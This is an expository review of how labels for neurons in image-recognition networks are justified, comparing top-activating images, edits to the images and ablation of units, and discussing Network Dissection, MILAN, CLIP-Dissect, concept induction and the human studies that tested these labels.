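# Top-Activating Images and Causal Tests as Evidence for Vision Neuron Labels

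## What a neuron label claims and what could test it

Neuron labelling is a practice in interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher uses a word or short phrase, such as "bird" or "brick wall", to describe what one small component of an image-processing network responds to. Software can now do this automatically, usually by describing the images on which the component responds most strongly. A label can fit those images well and still be wrong about what made the component respond, or about what the rest of the network does with the response. Researchers therefore differ on what justifies a label. Some rely on the strongest responses, some on experiments that change the image, and some on experiments that change the component.

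### From an image to a ranked list

An image network consists of layers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a *unit* as a part of the network that can have a meaning of its own, and counts any function that turns an input into a single number as a unit. A single neuron is the simplest case, and work on vision models often uses "neuron" and "unit" interchangeably.

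In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters over the image or the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, and a number is high where the input matches the filter's pattern. This grid is called a channel, or activation map. Because one filter produces the whole grid, researchers normally treat a channel as one unit.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a feedforward layer, which processes each patch separately. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) takes its transformer units from the feedforward layers. A neuron there has one activation per patch, so it yields a map too. *Finding and Editing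 Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) visualises these activations by arranging them in the layout of the patches and stretching the result over the image.

Nobody can rank images by a grid, so the next step reduces the map to one number. Let A be a unit's activation map on one image, with h rows and w columns. The two common choices are

- the mean, g(A) = (1/hw) · Σ Aᵢⱼ, taken over all positions;
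- the maximum, g(A) = max Aᵢⱼ.

A unit's "strongest" images can differ depending on whether they are ranked by the maximum or the mean of its activation map. A small bird in the corner of a photograph can produce a high maximum but a low mean, because the rest of the map stays near zero. A faint texture that covers the whole picture can produce a high mean with a low maximum. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), an automatic labelling method, uses the mean, as do Zimmermann and colleagues.

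The researcher then runs a *probe dataset*, a collection of images used to record the unit's behaviour, through the network and sorts the images by g. The images with the highest g, often 10 to 100 of them, are the *top-activating images*. A labelling tool searches for a phrase that fits these images, though Network Dissection, an early tool, instead matched activation maps against hand-drawn outlines of known objects. The *activation range* is the span of the unit's responses from lowest to highest, or a stated part of it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that the top images reflect only the extreme upper tail of the unit's responses.

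A ranking can also include only images from the probe dataset. If every bird in that dataset sits at a feeder, the ranking cannot show a bird anywhere else.

### One word, three claims

Suppose that a tool has labelled a unit "bird", and that all of the unit's top images show birds at garden feeders. (The example is invented.) The label looks right. But a person who accepts it may be accepting any of three claims:

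- **Association.** The unit fires when a bird is present.
- **Cause of the activation.** The bird's presence makes the unit fire.
- **Effect on the output.** The network uses the unit to recognise something, presumably birds.

The association claim is about naturally occurring images, and it has two halves. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which studies language models, states it as the claim that a neuron activates on *all and only* the inputs that the explanation picks out. Top images give evidence for part of the "only" half, that when the unit fires very strongly, there is a bird in the picture. They leave the "all" half untested, because an owl in a barn might rank far down the list, and someone who looked only at the top images would not find out.

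Stating the causal claim about the activation requires comparing two versions of the same image. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) write the presence of a concept as a variable C that is either 1 or 0, hold the rest of the image x fixed, and compare the unit's activation f(x, C = 1) with f(x, C = 0). If "bird" names a cause of the firing, the first value should be higher than the second. The comparison is always relative to the rest of the image. A bird might raise the activation in front of a hedge but not against open sky, in which case the label "bird" would omit the effect of the background.

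The claim about the output concerns the part of the network after the unit. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng split the network at the unit. The first part maps an image to the unit's activation, z. The second maps z and the activations of the layer's other units to the network's output. An *input-based* explanation approximates the first map, and an *output-based* explanation approximates the second. The three authors suggest that an ideal explanation would describe both maps, possibly in different words, so it may be a mistake to expect a single label to cover them.

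A unit's firing can be associated with birds even if birds don't cause it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, restate the standard point that a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with some third thing causing both. Here the third thing is the feeder, which brings birds into the photograph and may also drive the unit through its clear plastic tube or its row of perches. Birds and firing would then go together across the whole probe dataset even though the birds contributed nothing to the firing. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top images would probably show whole birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind them.

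The bird could also cause the unit to fire without the firing affecting the output. Later layers may give the unit almost no weight, or several other units may carry the same information, so that removing this one wouldn't change the output. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a concept that a model *encodes* and one that it *uses*.

In the reverse case, the network uses the unit to recognise birds even though birds do not make it fire. This could happen if the unit responds only to feeders, but feeders and garden birds nearly always appear together in the training photographs, and the network has learned to raise its score for "goldfinch" whenever the unit fires. So the claim that the network uses the unit does not guarantee the other two claims. Joshi and colleagues arrange kinds of evidence in a ladder, with intervention above observation, and hold that evidence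 from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. By that standard, both causal claims require an intervention, on the image to test whether birds make the unit fire and on the unit to test whether the network uses it to recognise birds.

### Changing the image

An *image intervention* generates, edits or occludes an image and measures the change in the unit's activation. The labelling method *LINE* (2026) includes a typical version, in which a generative model removes the object that the label names and preserves the rest of the scene. Kopf and colleagues instead use a generative model to make new images from the label, and compare the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary control images.

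One way to test the bird unit's label is to remove the bird from a top image and leave the feeder. If the activation falls, the bird contributed to it. If the activation doesn't change, the bird was not needed and the label is doubtful. Adding a feeder to a photograph of an empty garden tests whether a feeder can raise the activation without a bird. These two edits can't distinguish every possible driver of the unit, as the table of expected results shows. The last column adds a third edit, which places a bird in the empty garden without a feeder.

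| What drives the unit | Bird removed, feeder kept | Feeder added to empty garden | Bird added to empty garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | falls | no change | rises |
| Feeders | no change | rises | no change |
| Bird and feeder, only in combination | falls | no change | no change |
| Either one, each adding to the response | falls part of the way | rises | rises |
| The greenery around them | no change | no change | no change |

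A unit driven by birds and a unit driven only by the combination of bird and feeder give the same results on the first two edits. Someone who ran only those edits would confirm the label "bird" for a unit that does not respond to birds in a forest. The edit in the last column distinguishes the two units. The activation of a unit driven by greenery is already high in the empty garden, so none of the edits changes it.

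All of this assumes that the edit changes only the labeled feature. A generative model that removes a bird has to fill the space with something else, and the unit may respond to that new content.

### Changing the unit

A *unit intervention* changes a unit's activation while keeping the image fixed, and measures the change in the network's output. *Ablation* is the most common form. In *zero ablation*, the experimenter sets the activation to zero (for a convolutional channel, at every position of the map) and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In *mean ablation*, the experimenter instead sets it to the unit's average activation over a reference set of images.

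Suppose the experimenter zeroes the bird unit and runs the network again on the photographs of birds at feeders. If the network now misses birds that it recognised before, the unit contributed to recognising them. If the output does not change, the network did not depend on the unit for those photographs, at least while the other units were intact. Neither result shows whether the bird or the feeder was activating the unit, because when a photograph contains both, zeroing a unit that responds to birds can reduce recognition by exactly the same amount as zeroing one that responds to feeders. Ablation therefore tests a different claim from image editing, not a stricter version of the same claim.

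Zero is a convenient value but not obviously a neutral one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, describes it as arbitrary for the model, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's resting state. If the bird unit is moderately active on nearly every image, zeroing it gives the later layers a value they almost never receive. Part of the damage would then come from the unusual value rather than the loss of information about birds. Mean ablation avoids the worst of this problem by keeping the unit's typical level and removing only what varies from image to image. The experimenter can also insert the unit's activation from another image. Huang and colleagues do this with text inputs, and for the bird unit it would mean running a feeder photograph with the activation recorded on a photograph of an empty garden.

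The measured effect also depends on which images are used. A unit may have a considerable effect on photographs that activate it only weakly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) defines Top Impact as the share of a unit's total effect that occurs on its most strongly activating images.

### Units that do not fit one word

So far, only one thing has driven the bird unit, even if the label names the wrong one. But many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cars and cats. If the bird unit also fired for bicycle wheels, but somewhat less strongly, its top images would still show only birds at feeders, and removing the bird would still lower the activation.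 The label would pass both checks even though it omits the unit's response to wheels.

One explanation for such units is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons. The meaningful unit would then be a *direction* in the layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons, rather than a single neuron. Researchers look for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active parts. Each part is called an *SAE feature*. An SAE feature has one activation per input, or one per position that researchers can average, so the tools that rank images for neurons and label them also work for SAE features.

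Researchers hope that SAE features will be cleaner than neurons. Whether or not they are, some of the three claims can be true of a feature while others are false, as with neurons. Joshi and colleagues note that an SAE learns a sparse basis that reconstructs its training data well, but that this basis is not necessarily the unique or correct one. They also note that an automatic description that predicts when a feature activates is still only evidence of association. For example, an SAE feature labelled "bird" could be responding to feeders.

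### Why software writes the labels, and what a wrong one costs

Careful manual study of a unit can produce good explanations, but it takes too much work to repeat for every unit in a network. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, has 12 blocks with 3,072 feedforward neurons in each, according to *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025). That makes 36,864 neurons, not counting the features of any SAE trained on the model. A person who spent ten minutes on each neuron would need about three years of full-time work. Automatic labelling is the only realistic way to cover a whole network, but it means nobody has looked closely at most of the labels.

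A wrong neuron label can do harm when people act on it. Huang and colleagues list safety assessments, bias detection and model editing among the uses researchers have in mind for such explanations, and all of these involve acting on the label. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a wildlife classifier recognises animals by the animals themselves or by their surroundings. She finds that its bird categories depend heavily on a unit labelled "bird", and is reassured. If the unit actually responds to feeders, the label has led her to miss the fault she was looking for, and the classifier may fail on birds photographed away from feeders.

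An engineer who wants the network to stop recognising birds might set the unit labelled "bird" to zero. If other units carry the same information, the network will go on recognising birds as before, even if the label is correct about what makes the unit fire. For this purpose, he needs to know how the unit affects the output, while the auditor also needed to know what caused the activation.

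## The case for labelling from the strongest activations

Labelling from the strongest activations has lasted almost a decade, through several generations of tools, and there are good reasons for it.

The main reason to label a unit from its strongest activations is statistical. A unit's activation sums many influences, most of which have little to do with what the unit is selective for. In an invented example with 50,000 probe images, these background influences vary around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they alone push the activation above 4 on only one or two images. If a bird adds 8, and 50 of the images contain birds, practically all 50 will rank at the top, and the unit's preference will be easy to see. The middle of the ranking is nearly useless by comparison, because background influences determine the order there. The argument requires the bird's effect to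 be large. If a bird added only 0.5, the top 50 would usually contain no birds.

Finding top images also takes little compute. One pass of the probe dataset through a network ranks the images for every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues needed these rankings for nine networks, over the whole training set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They pessimistically estimated four hours per network on a single graphics card. Synthesising images that maximise a unit's activation, the main alternative, took 25 cards about 12 hours for 100 units of a typical network.

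And people can read photographs. No one needs training to look at nine pictures and notice that they all contain stripes.

One can defend labelling a unit from its top images without claiming that these images establish what causes it to fire. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) concede that the regions where a unit fires do not completely characterise its function. They claim that these regions contain enough information to act on, which an experiment can check.

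### Choosing from a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first tool that automatically labelled every unit of a network. It relies on Broden, a dataset in which people marked the pixels belonging to each item on a fixed list of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours.

1. Run all Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
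2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all images together.
3. Stretch each map to the size of its image x and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked area M(x).
4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with L(x), the area that annotators marked as c.

The comparison uses *intersection over union*, the area that the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

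IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|, with both sums over all images.

The best-scoring concept becomes the label if its IoU exceeds 0.04. That cutoff could not be much higher, because the marked pixels make up only about 0.5% of the dataset. If birds covered 5% of all pixels, a unit whose marked pixels all lay on birds would score no more than 0.5/5 = 0.1. A concept that covered more than 12.5% of all pixels could never pass. With a cutoff this low, a unit can be labelled "bird" even if almost 24 of every 25 bird pixels are unmarked. Those unmarked pixels still lower the score, because they enlarge the union. A tool that uses only top images has no such penalty, so Network Dissection gives at least some weight to the "all" half of the association claim, that the unit fires whenever a bird is present.

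Bau and colleagues also used the tool to check whether single units are worth labelling. If random mixtures of units matched named concepts just as often, a match would be poor evidence that a particular unit has a meaning of its own. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than random mixtures. The strongest activations of single units therefore have some structure that those of random mixtures lack.

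*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) relaxed the limit of one word per unit. It kept the concept masks but let a label combine them with AND, OR and NOT. AND keeps the pixels that two concepts share, OR keeps the pixels of either, and NOT keeps everything outside a concept. A hypothetical unit that fires for garden birds and for feeders could receive "(bird OR feeder) AND NOT water", and a polysemantic unit could receive "bird OR wheel". Such labels are a real improvement for units that do not fit one word, but every added connective multiplies the number of formulas to try, and the extra detail may not help a reader. When Hernandez and colleagues compared labels with human descriptions of the same units, using a text-similarity score called BERTScore, the formulas scored between 0.01 and 0.03 and Network Dissection's single words between 0.21 and 0.25. This comparison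 doesn't isolate the effect of using logical labels, because the version of Network Dissection it used had a larger vocabulary.

### Writing captions for the top images

Neither tool can produce a label outside its list. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to splashes of water, which has no clear equivalent in the lists. Their own tool, MILAN, generates free text. It represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, and masks each image to show where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. A captioning model then describes what the highlighted regions have in common. To train that model, the researchers collected these image sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks and paid three people per unit to write descriptions.

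Captions tend to be too general. A person who sees text on screens may just write "text". MILAN corrects for this with *pointwise mutual information*, which rewards a description for fitting this unit better than it fits units in general. For a description d and a unit's set of masked images E, the score is

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe this set with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The weight λ is 0.2. Suppose that people would write "text" for a given set with probability 0.10 and "text on screens" with probability 0.06, but that across all units the two have probabilities 0.05 and 0.0005. An ordinary captioner would choose "text". With natural logarithms, MILAN's scores are −1.70 for "text" and −1.29 for "text on screens", so the specific description wins. (These probabilities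 are invented too.)

On networks that it had not seen in training, MILAN's descriptions reached BERTScores between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human ones, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the same captioner without the correction. Since the human annotators had looked at the same top regions, these scores measure how well MILAN describes the images, but they can't show that the images are a good guide to the unit. MILAN also made some clear errors. It left the cupcakes out of its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes, called brass instruments noodle dishes, and sometimes described the surroundings of the masked region instead of the region itself. This last error could lead MILAN to label a feeder unit as a bird unit even when the mask is on the feeder.

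### Matching images to words with CLIP

MILAN still needs tens of thousands of human descriptions. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* avoids this need by using CLIP, an existing model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when an image and a text match. CLIP-Dissect first computes how well each probe image matches each candidate word. The candidates are usually the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's mean activation on each image and picks the word whose matches across the images best fit those activations.

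The choice of measure for "best fits" made a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng compared four measures on the final layer of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, because each unit there stands for a known ImageNet category and so has a correct label. With ImageNet's validation images as the probe dataset, cosine similarity, which uses the activations on all images, gave the right category for 15.9% of the units. Three measures that concentrate on the top of the ranking gave it for 87.0%, 89.8% and 95.0%. This is probably the best quantitative argument for the strongest-activation view. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that cosine similarity probably does worse because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. However, training pushes final-layer units, unlike hidden units, to respond to one category above all others.

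The measure that reached 95.0% is *soft-WPMI*, a softened form of weighted pointwise mutual information. Ordinary WPMI takes a fixed set of top images and multiplies together the probabilities that CLIP assigns to the word t on each of them. One odd picture in the set can then ruin a good label. Soft-WPMI replaces the fixed set with a probability m(x) that image x belongs to the set:

score(t) = Σ log[1 + m(x)·(p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t).

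In this formula, p(t | x) is CLIP's probability for the word on image x, and p(t) is an estimate of how well the word fits the layer's units in general. Oikarinen and Weng set λ to 1 and let m(x) fall linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. For all other images m(x) is zero, which makes their term log 1 = 0, so only 100 images affect the score. If CLIP gives the word a probability of zero on the hundredth image, that image adds log(1 − 0.97), or about −3.5, to the label's score. The same mismatch on the top image adds about −6.2. No single image can lower the score by more than that, so a good label can still score well despite a few mismatches.

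CLIP also lets the tool name concepts that don't appear in the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, as the probe images and recovered the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. The tool identified heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful but slightly alarming, because nobody could have verified these correct labels by looking at the top images, and such checks are supposed to be one of the advantages of the approach.

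Other mistakes happen when a label names something that often appears with the feature a unit detects. The tool labelled one early-layer unit "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" that probably detects blue. Human annotators made the same mistake with the second unit. A unit that fired for white backgrounds received a label that didn't mention the background, perhaps because CLIP receives the whole image without a mask showing where the unit fired.

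Describe-and-Dissect, a later tool, also works without a fixed word list. It uses an image-captioning model to describe a unit's top images and a language model to condense the captions into candidate labels, so it does not need human descriptions of units either.

Oikarinen and Weng timed four of these tools on the same hardware, with five layers of ResNet-50 to label.

| Tool | Activations behind the label | Source of the words | Time |
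|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | top 0.5% of map positions | fixed list with outlined examples | over 4 hours |
| Compositional Explanations | thresholded maps, as in Network Dissection | the same kind of list, with AND, OR and NOT | well over 14 hours |
| MILAN | 15 top images with masks | captioner trained on human descriptions | 55 min 30 s |
| CLIP-Dissect | 100 top images | any word list, matched by CLIP | 3 min 50 s |

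Over time, labelling methods have come to use a wider vocabulary and need fewer resources. But the evidence behind each label has become weaker in one respect, because MILAN and CLIP-Dissect have no penalty comparable to Network Dissection's for unmarked pixels.

### Acting on the labels

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether such labels are good enough to repair a faulty network. They created the fault by training ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on 10 ImageNet categories with 1,000 images each, and printing the correct category name in the top-left corner of half the training images. They printed a random category name, usually the wrong one, on the test images. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% when there was no misleading text.

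They then labelled 1,024 units with MILAN and picked out the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these units on its own to measure how much accuracy fell on images without misleading text, then deleted the units one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on images with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text. When they ignored the labels and applied the same procedure to all units, the gain was less than one point. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers used images with misleading text to decide how many units to delete. When they made that decision without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

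This seems fairly good evidence that the labels contributed something, since the two procedures differed only in whether they used them. It supports the "text" labels as a group more than any one of them, because 287 of the 300 units stayed in place. The result also doesn't depend on the labels being exactly right, since a unit that responded to any small high-contrast marks in a corner would have been just as worth deleting.

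The same researchers used MILAN to audit networks trained on images with all faces blurred for privacy. They found 142 units selective for faces in these networks, and 213 in the corresponding networks trained on unblurred images. Some of the 142 appeared to respond mainly to female or to Asian faces. The researchers sensibly used the labels to find candidate units, then inspected each one by hand before counting it.

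Oikarinen and Weng offer more indirect evidence that labels from top images carry some information about how a network uses its units, though they leave most of that use unexplained. For each image, they took the hidden unit that contributed most to the network's answer and guessed the answer from that unit's label alone. The guess was right for 10.28% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. They also found that hidden and final-layer units connected by a large weight tend to have similar labels, but the correlation between weight and label similarity was only 0.12 across all two million weights.

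### What people learn from top images

In the simplest human study, people see a label and a unit's top images and judge whether they match. Two evaluators did this for CLIP-Dissect on 500 units, with 10 images each, and gave an average score of 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a larger crowdsourced study, the average rating was 3.57 out of 5. Words picked at random received 2.61, high enough to suggest that many raters were generous. In both studies, raters judged the labels against the same images the labelling tool had used to produce them. A unit that responds to bird feeders would therefore be rated a good match for "bird" if its top images also contained birds.

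Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that people who understand what makes a unit fire should be able to predict the effect of changing the image. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, an early ImageNet network. They then saw two copies of another photograph that activated the unit strongly, each with a square patch hiding a different part. The researchers had placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

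The test had five groups of 50 participants. Four groups saw reference images: the top natural images, synthetic images, a mixture of both, or natural images with everything blurred except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images and still chose correctly in 60% of trials. Accuracy was about 66% to 68% with each kind of reference image, with no significant difference between them. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gave 63% accuracy without any knowledge of the unit.

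Top images added around seven percentage points to what people could guess without them. This is discouraging for the causal reading of a label, because a label that a tool writes from the same images is unlikely to contain much more about causes than the images do. The result has limits, since all patches had the same size and shape and might cover the decisive detail only partly. Participants also did better when the two patches differed more in their effect. The average hides differences between units, as participants did well on some, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but hardly understood many others.

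The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found much more encouraging results. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the top images. One new photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. Across nine networks and 767 units, people were right about 80% of the time with natural reference images. They did worse with synthetic ones in every network where the researchers tested both. This supports the claim that people can interpret top photographs, and that photographs are better reference images than synthetic ones.

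But the task might not require anyone to understand the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, pointed out that people can use the least-activating images to find the answer by elimination. If these all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be correct, whatever the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they ran the task again for two of the networks and replaced the nine top images with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These should reveal almost nothing about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50% if the task required understanding it.

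Accuracy dropped to 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. Using these figures as baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored higher in the 2023 study, with 83% to the transformer's 80%, but Colin and colleagues calculate that the transformer gains 27 points over its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23.

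The 2023 result still holds after the control. Most of the accuracy above 50% disappeared without the top images, so people were learning something real from them. The more interesting comparison may be with the 2021 occlusion study, which showed people no least-activating images and had its own baseline. Top images raised accuracy by about 25 points when people had to recognise another image from the top of the ranking, and by about seven when they had to predict which part of an image mattered. The tasks differ in other ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is what one would expect if top images were good evidence of association and poor evidence of cause.

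Colin and colleagues then designed tasks without a wrong alternative to eliminate. For SAE features from six vision transformers, they showed participants nine top images, a synthetic image, and heatmaps of where the feature fired. Participants then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the feature to fire. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the point of strongest activation, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose model, to 86 for an ordinary ImageNet classifier. These are respectable scores for strong activations, at least when people can also see where in each image they occur. In a separate task, participants described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model on which the clicks had been least accurate, so a set of top images can evidently seem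 clearer than it is.

### Further down the ranking

All these results concern images near the top of a unit's activation range, but a label is usually meant to cover more than those. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated their 2023 experiment with less extreme photographs for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on image–caption pairs. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating photographs to be sorted from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating ones from correspondingly less extreme low percentiles.

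Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, from the extreme top to the 99th percentile, and kept falling after that. With synthetic reference images, accuracy was close to chance in the only harder version the researchers tried. The units that people understood best in the easy task did not reliably remain the best understood in the harder ones.

A defender of top images could object that the harder task is unfair. If a unit does one thing when it fires very strongly and another when it fires moderately, nobody could learn the second from examples of the first. To check this, the researchers examined the distribution of activations for 15 units of another network, GoogLeNet. Each distribution had one smooth hump with no separate peak at the top, and they concluded that strong and moderate activations probably reflect the same behaviour. Their evidence does not prove this, because a unit that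 responds strongly to birds and a little less strongly to wheels can also have a smooth distribution. But if the objection is correct, it also counts against the labels, because the top images show only one of the unit's behaviours.

Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar check on labels from their own tool, CLIP-Dissect. They took the units it had rated most interpretable in two networks and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's ranking. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but in the top 1% and 5%, many images showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple properties fitted better than labels for objects. They judged the fit by eye and did not score it, but they were testing their own tool on its most favourable cases.

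One suggested explanation for why lower-ranked images stop matching a unit's label is that the probe dataset runs out of examples. For narrow labels this must be partly right. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each category, so a perfect goldfinch detector would rank all the goldfinches in the top 0.1%, and the next images would have to show something else. The explanation works less well for broad labels. The categories include 118 dog breeds, which gives 5,900 dog images, so a unit for dogs in general should not run out of them within the top 1%.

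A label that depends on so few images can also be manipulated. In published work, researchers have changed a unit's top images with little loss of model accuracy.

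## The case for testing labels with new and edited images

A labelling tool chooses its label to fit a unit's top images, so some researchers treat the label as a hypothesis and accept it only if it correctly predicts the unit's response to images chosen to test it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, compare this with neuroscience, where researchers record a neuron's activity, guess its function from the recordings, and check the guess in a controlled experiment. They argue that most labelling tools propose labels without testing them.

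To test a label, an experimenter can search for new photographs of the labelled thing, generate images from the label, or edit a photograph so that only the labelled thing disappears. The tests get stronger in that order because the experimenter controls more of what differs between the images, but they also get easier to do incorrectly.

### New photographs

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, found labels that fitted the recorded activations almost perfectly and then failed on new photographs. They had trained a convolutional network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and they labelled the 64 units of a layer near its output by *concept induction*, a form of automated logical reasoning. For each unit, they put the images that activated it to at least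 80% of its maximum into a positive set P, and the images at 20% or below into a negative set N. Each image came with a list of the objects in it, and the researchers linked these objects to a hierarchy of about two million concepts drawn from Wikipedia. A program then searched for the concept, or pair of concepts, that best separated P from N. It scored each candidate E by

coverage(E) = (images in P that E describes + images in N that E does not describe) / (all images in P and N).

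Coverage was above 0.96 for every unit that fired. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and ran the resulting images through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its new images activated the unit, and only 20 labels passed. The label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but under 4% of its new images activated the unit. For "dishcloth, toaster", which had a coverage of 0.999, the figure was 16%.

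A label can have high coverage without describing any of the positive images, because it gets credit for every negative image it doesn't describe. In an invented example with 5 positive and 995 negative images, a label that described none of the 1,000 would still score 0.995. Nobody would have spotted the problem with these labels from the score alone.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and ten scene categories from another dataset, and 32 of the 64 units passed. They had held back a fifth of the retrieved images to check whether each confirmed unit responded more strongly to its own label's images than to images retrieved for other labels. The difference was statistically significant for all but three of the 32 units, those labelled "cars", "plant" and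 "field".

A confirmed label can still be a poor guide to when the unit fires. One unit passed with the label "snowy mountain" because it responded to 95% of the snowy-mountain images, but it also responded to about 53% of the other images. The criterion allows this because it counts only images that match the label, so a unit that responded to every image would pass with any label.

The 53% also sounds worse than it is, because any activation above zero seems to have counted as a response. Dalal and colleagues gave the cut-off in their 2023 study as 80% of the unit's maximum activation, but their own figures contradict this. For a unit labelled "cross walk", the cut-off would be 8.72. They report that 91% of one set of test images exceeded it, but the median activation they report for the same images is 4.13, so at least half of them must have fallen below it. *Error-margin Analysis for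 Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), repeats percentages from the 2023 study in columns headed "greater than zero", so the cut-off was evidently zero. The 2026 figures fit the same reading. The snowy-mountain unit's median activation was 5.99 on snowy mountains and 0.23 on the other images, and a cut-off that 53% of the other images exceeded cannot have been higher than 0.23. The unit therefore responds far more strongly to snowy mountains than to most other things, but it also responds faintly to many things its label leaves out.

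The follow-up describes the gap using the search-engine terms *recall*, the share of the label's images that activate the unit, and *precision*, the share of activating images that show the labelled thing. These match the "all" and "only" halves of the association claim. The confirmation test measures recall, but someone who wants to treat the unit's activation as a sign of a snowy mountain needs to know the precision, which depends on how common snowy mountains are. If they appeared in one image out of 20, only about 9% of the images that activated the unit at all would show one.

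Ignoring weak responses improves precision. In the 2023 network, a unit labelled "building" responded to 72% of the images retrieved for other labels. That share fell to 40% when counting only responses above 20% of the unit's maximum, to 12% above 40%, and to 2% above 60%. A stricter cut-off will also miss some buildings. Requiring several related units to respond together improves precision too. One "skyscraper" unit responded to 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others, while a group of four related units responded together to 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others.

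Dalal and colleagues propose to report how often a unit exceeds the cut-off on images without the labelled content as the label's error margin. For a unit labelled "buffet", this rate is about 12% at the 20% cut-off. If buffets are rare, most of the unit's detections could still be wrong, as with the snowy mountains, so the rate doesn't support their conclusion that at most about 12% are wrong. The margin also varied with the source of the images. On photographs from the scene dataset, the unit exceeded the same cut-off on 26% of images without a buffet.

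New photographs have the same weakness as the probe dataset because they also show things in their usual surroundings. The "cross walk" unit responded to some images found by searching for central reservations, roads with cars, and fire hydrants. The researchers conjecture that other parts of the road may have triggered it. Images found by searching for crosswalks also show plenty of road, so the unit's success on them can't show whether it responds to the crosswalk or the road. For the bird unit, a web search would at least find many birds away from feeders. Such a search could therefore expose a label that was wrong because of a quirk of the probe dataset, but not one that was wrong because two things appear together nearly everywhere.

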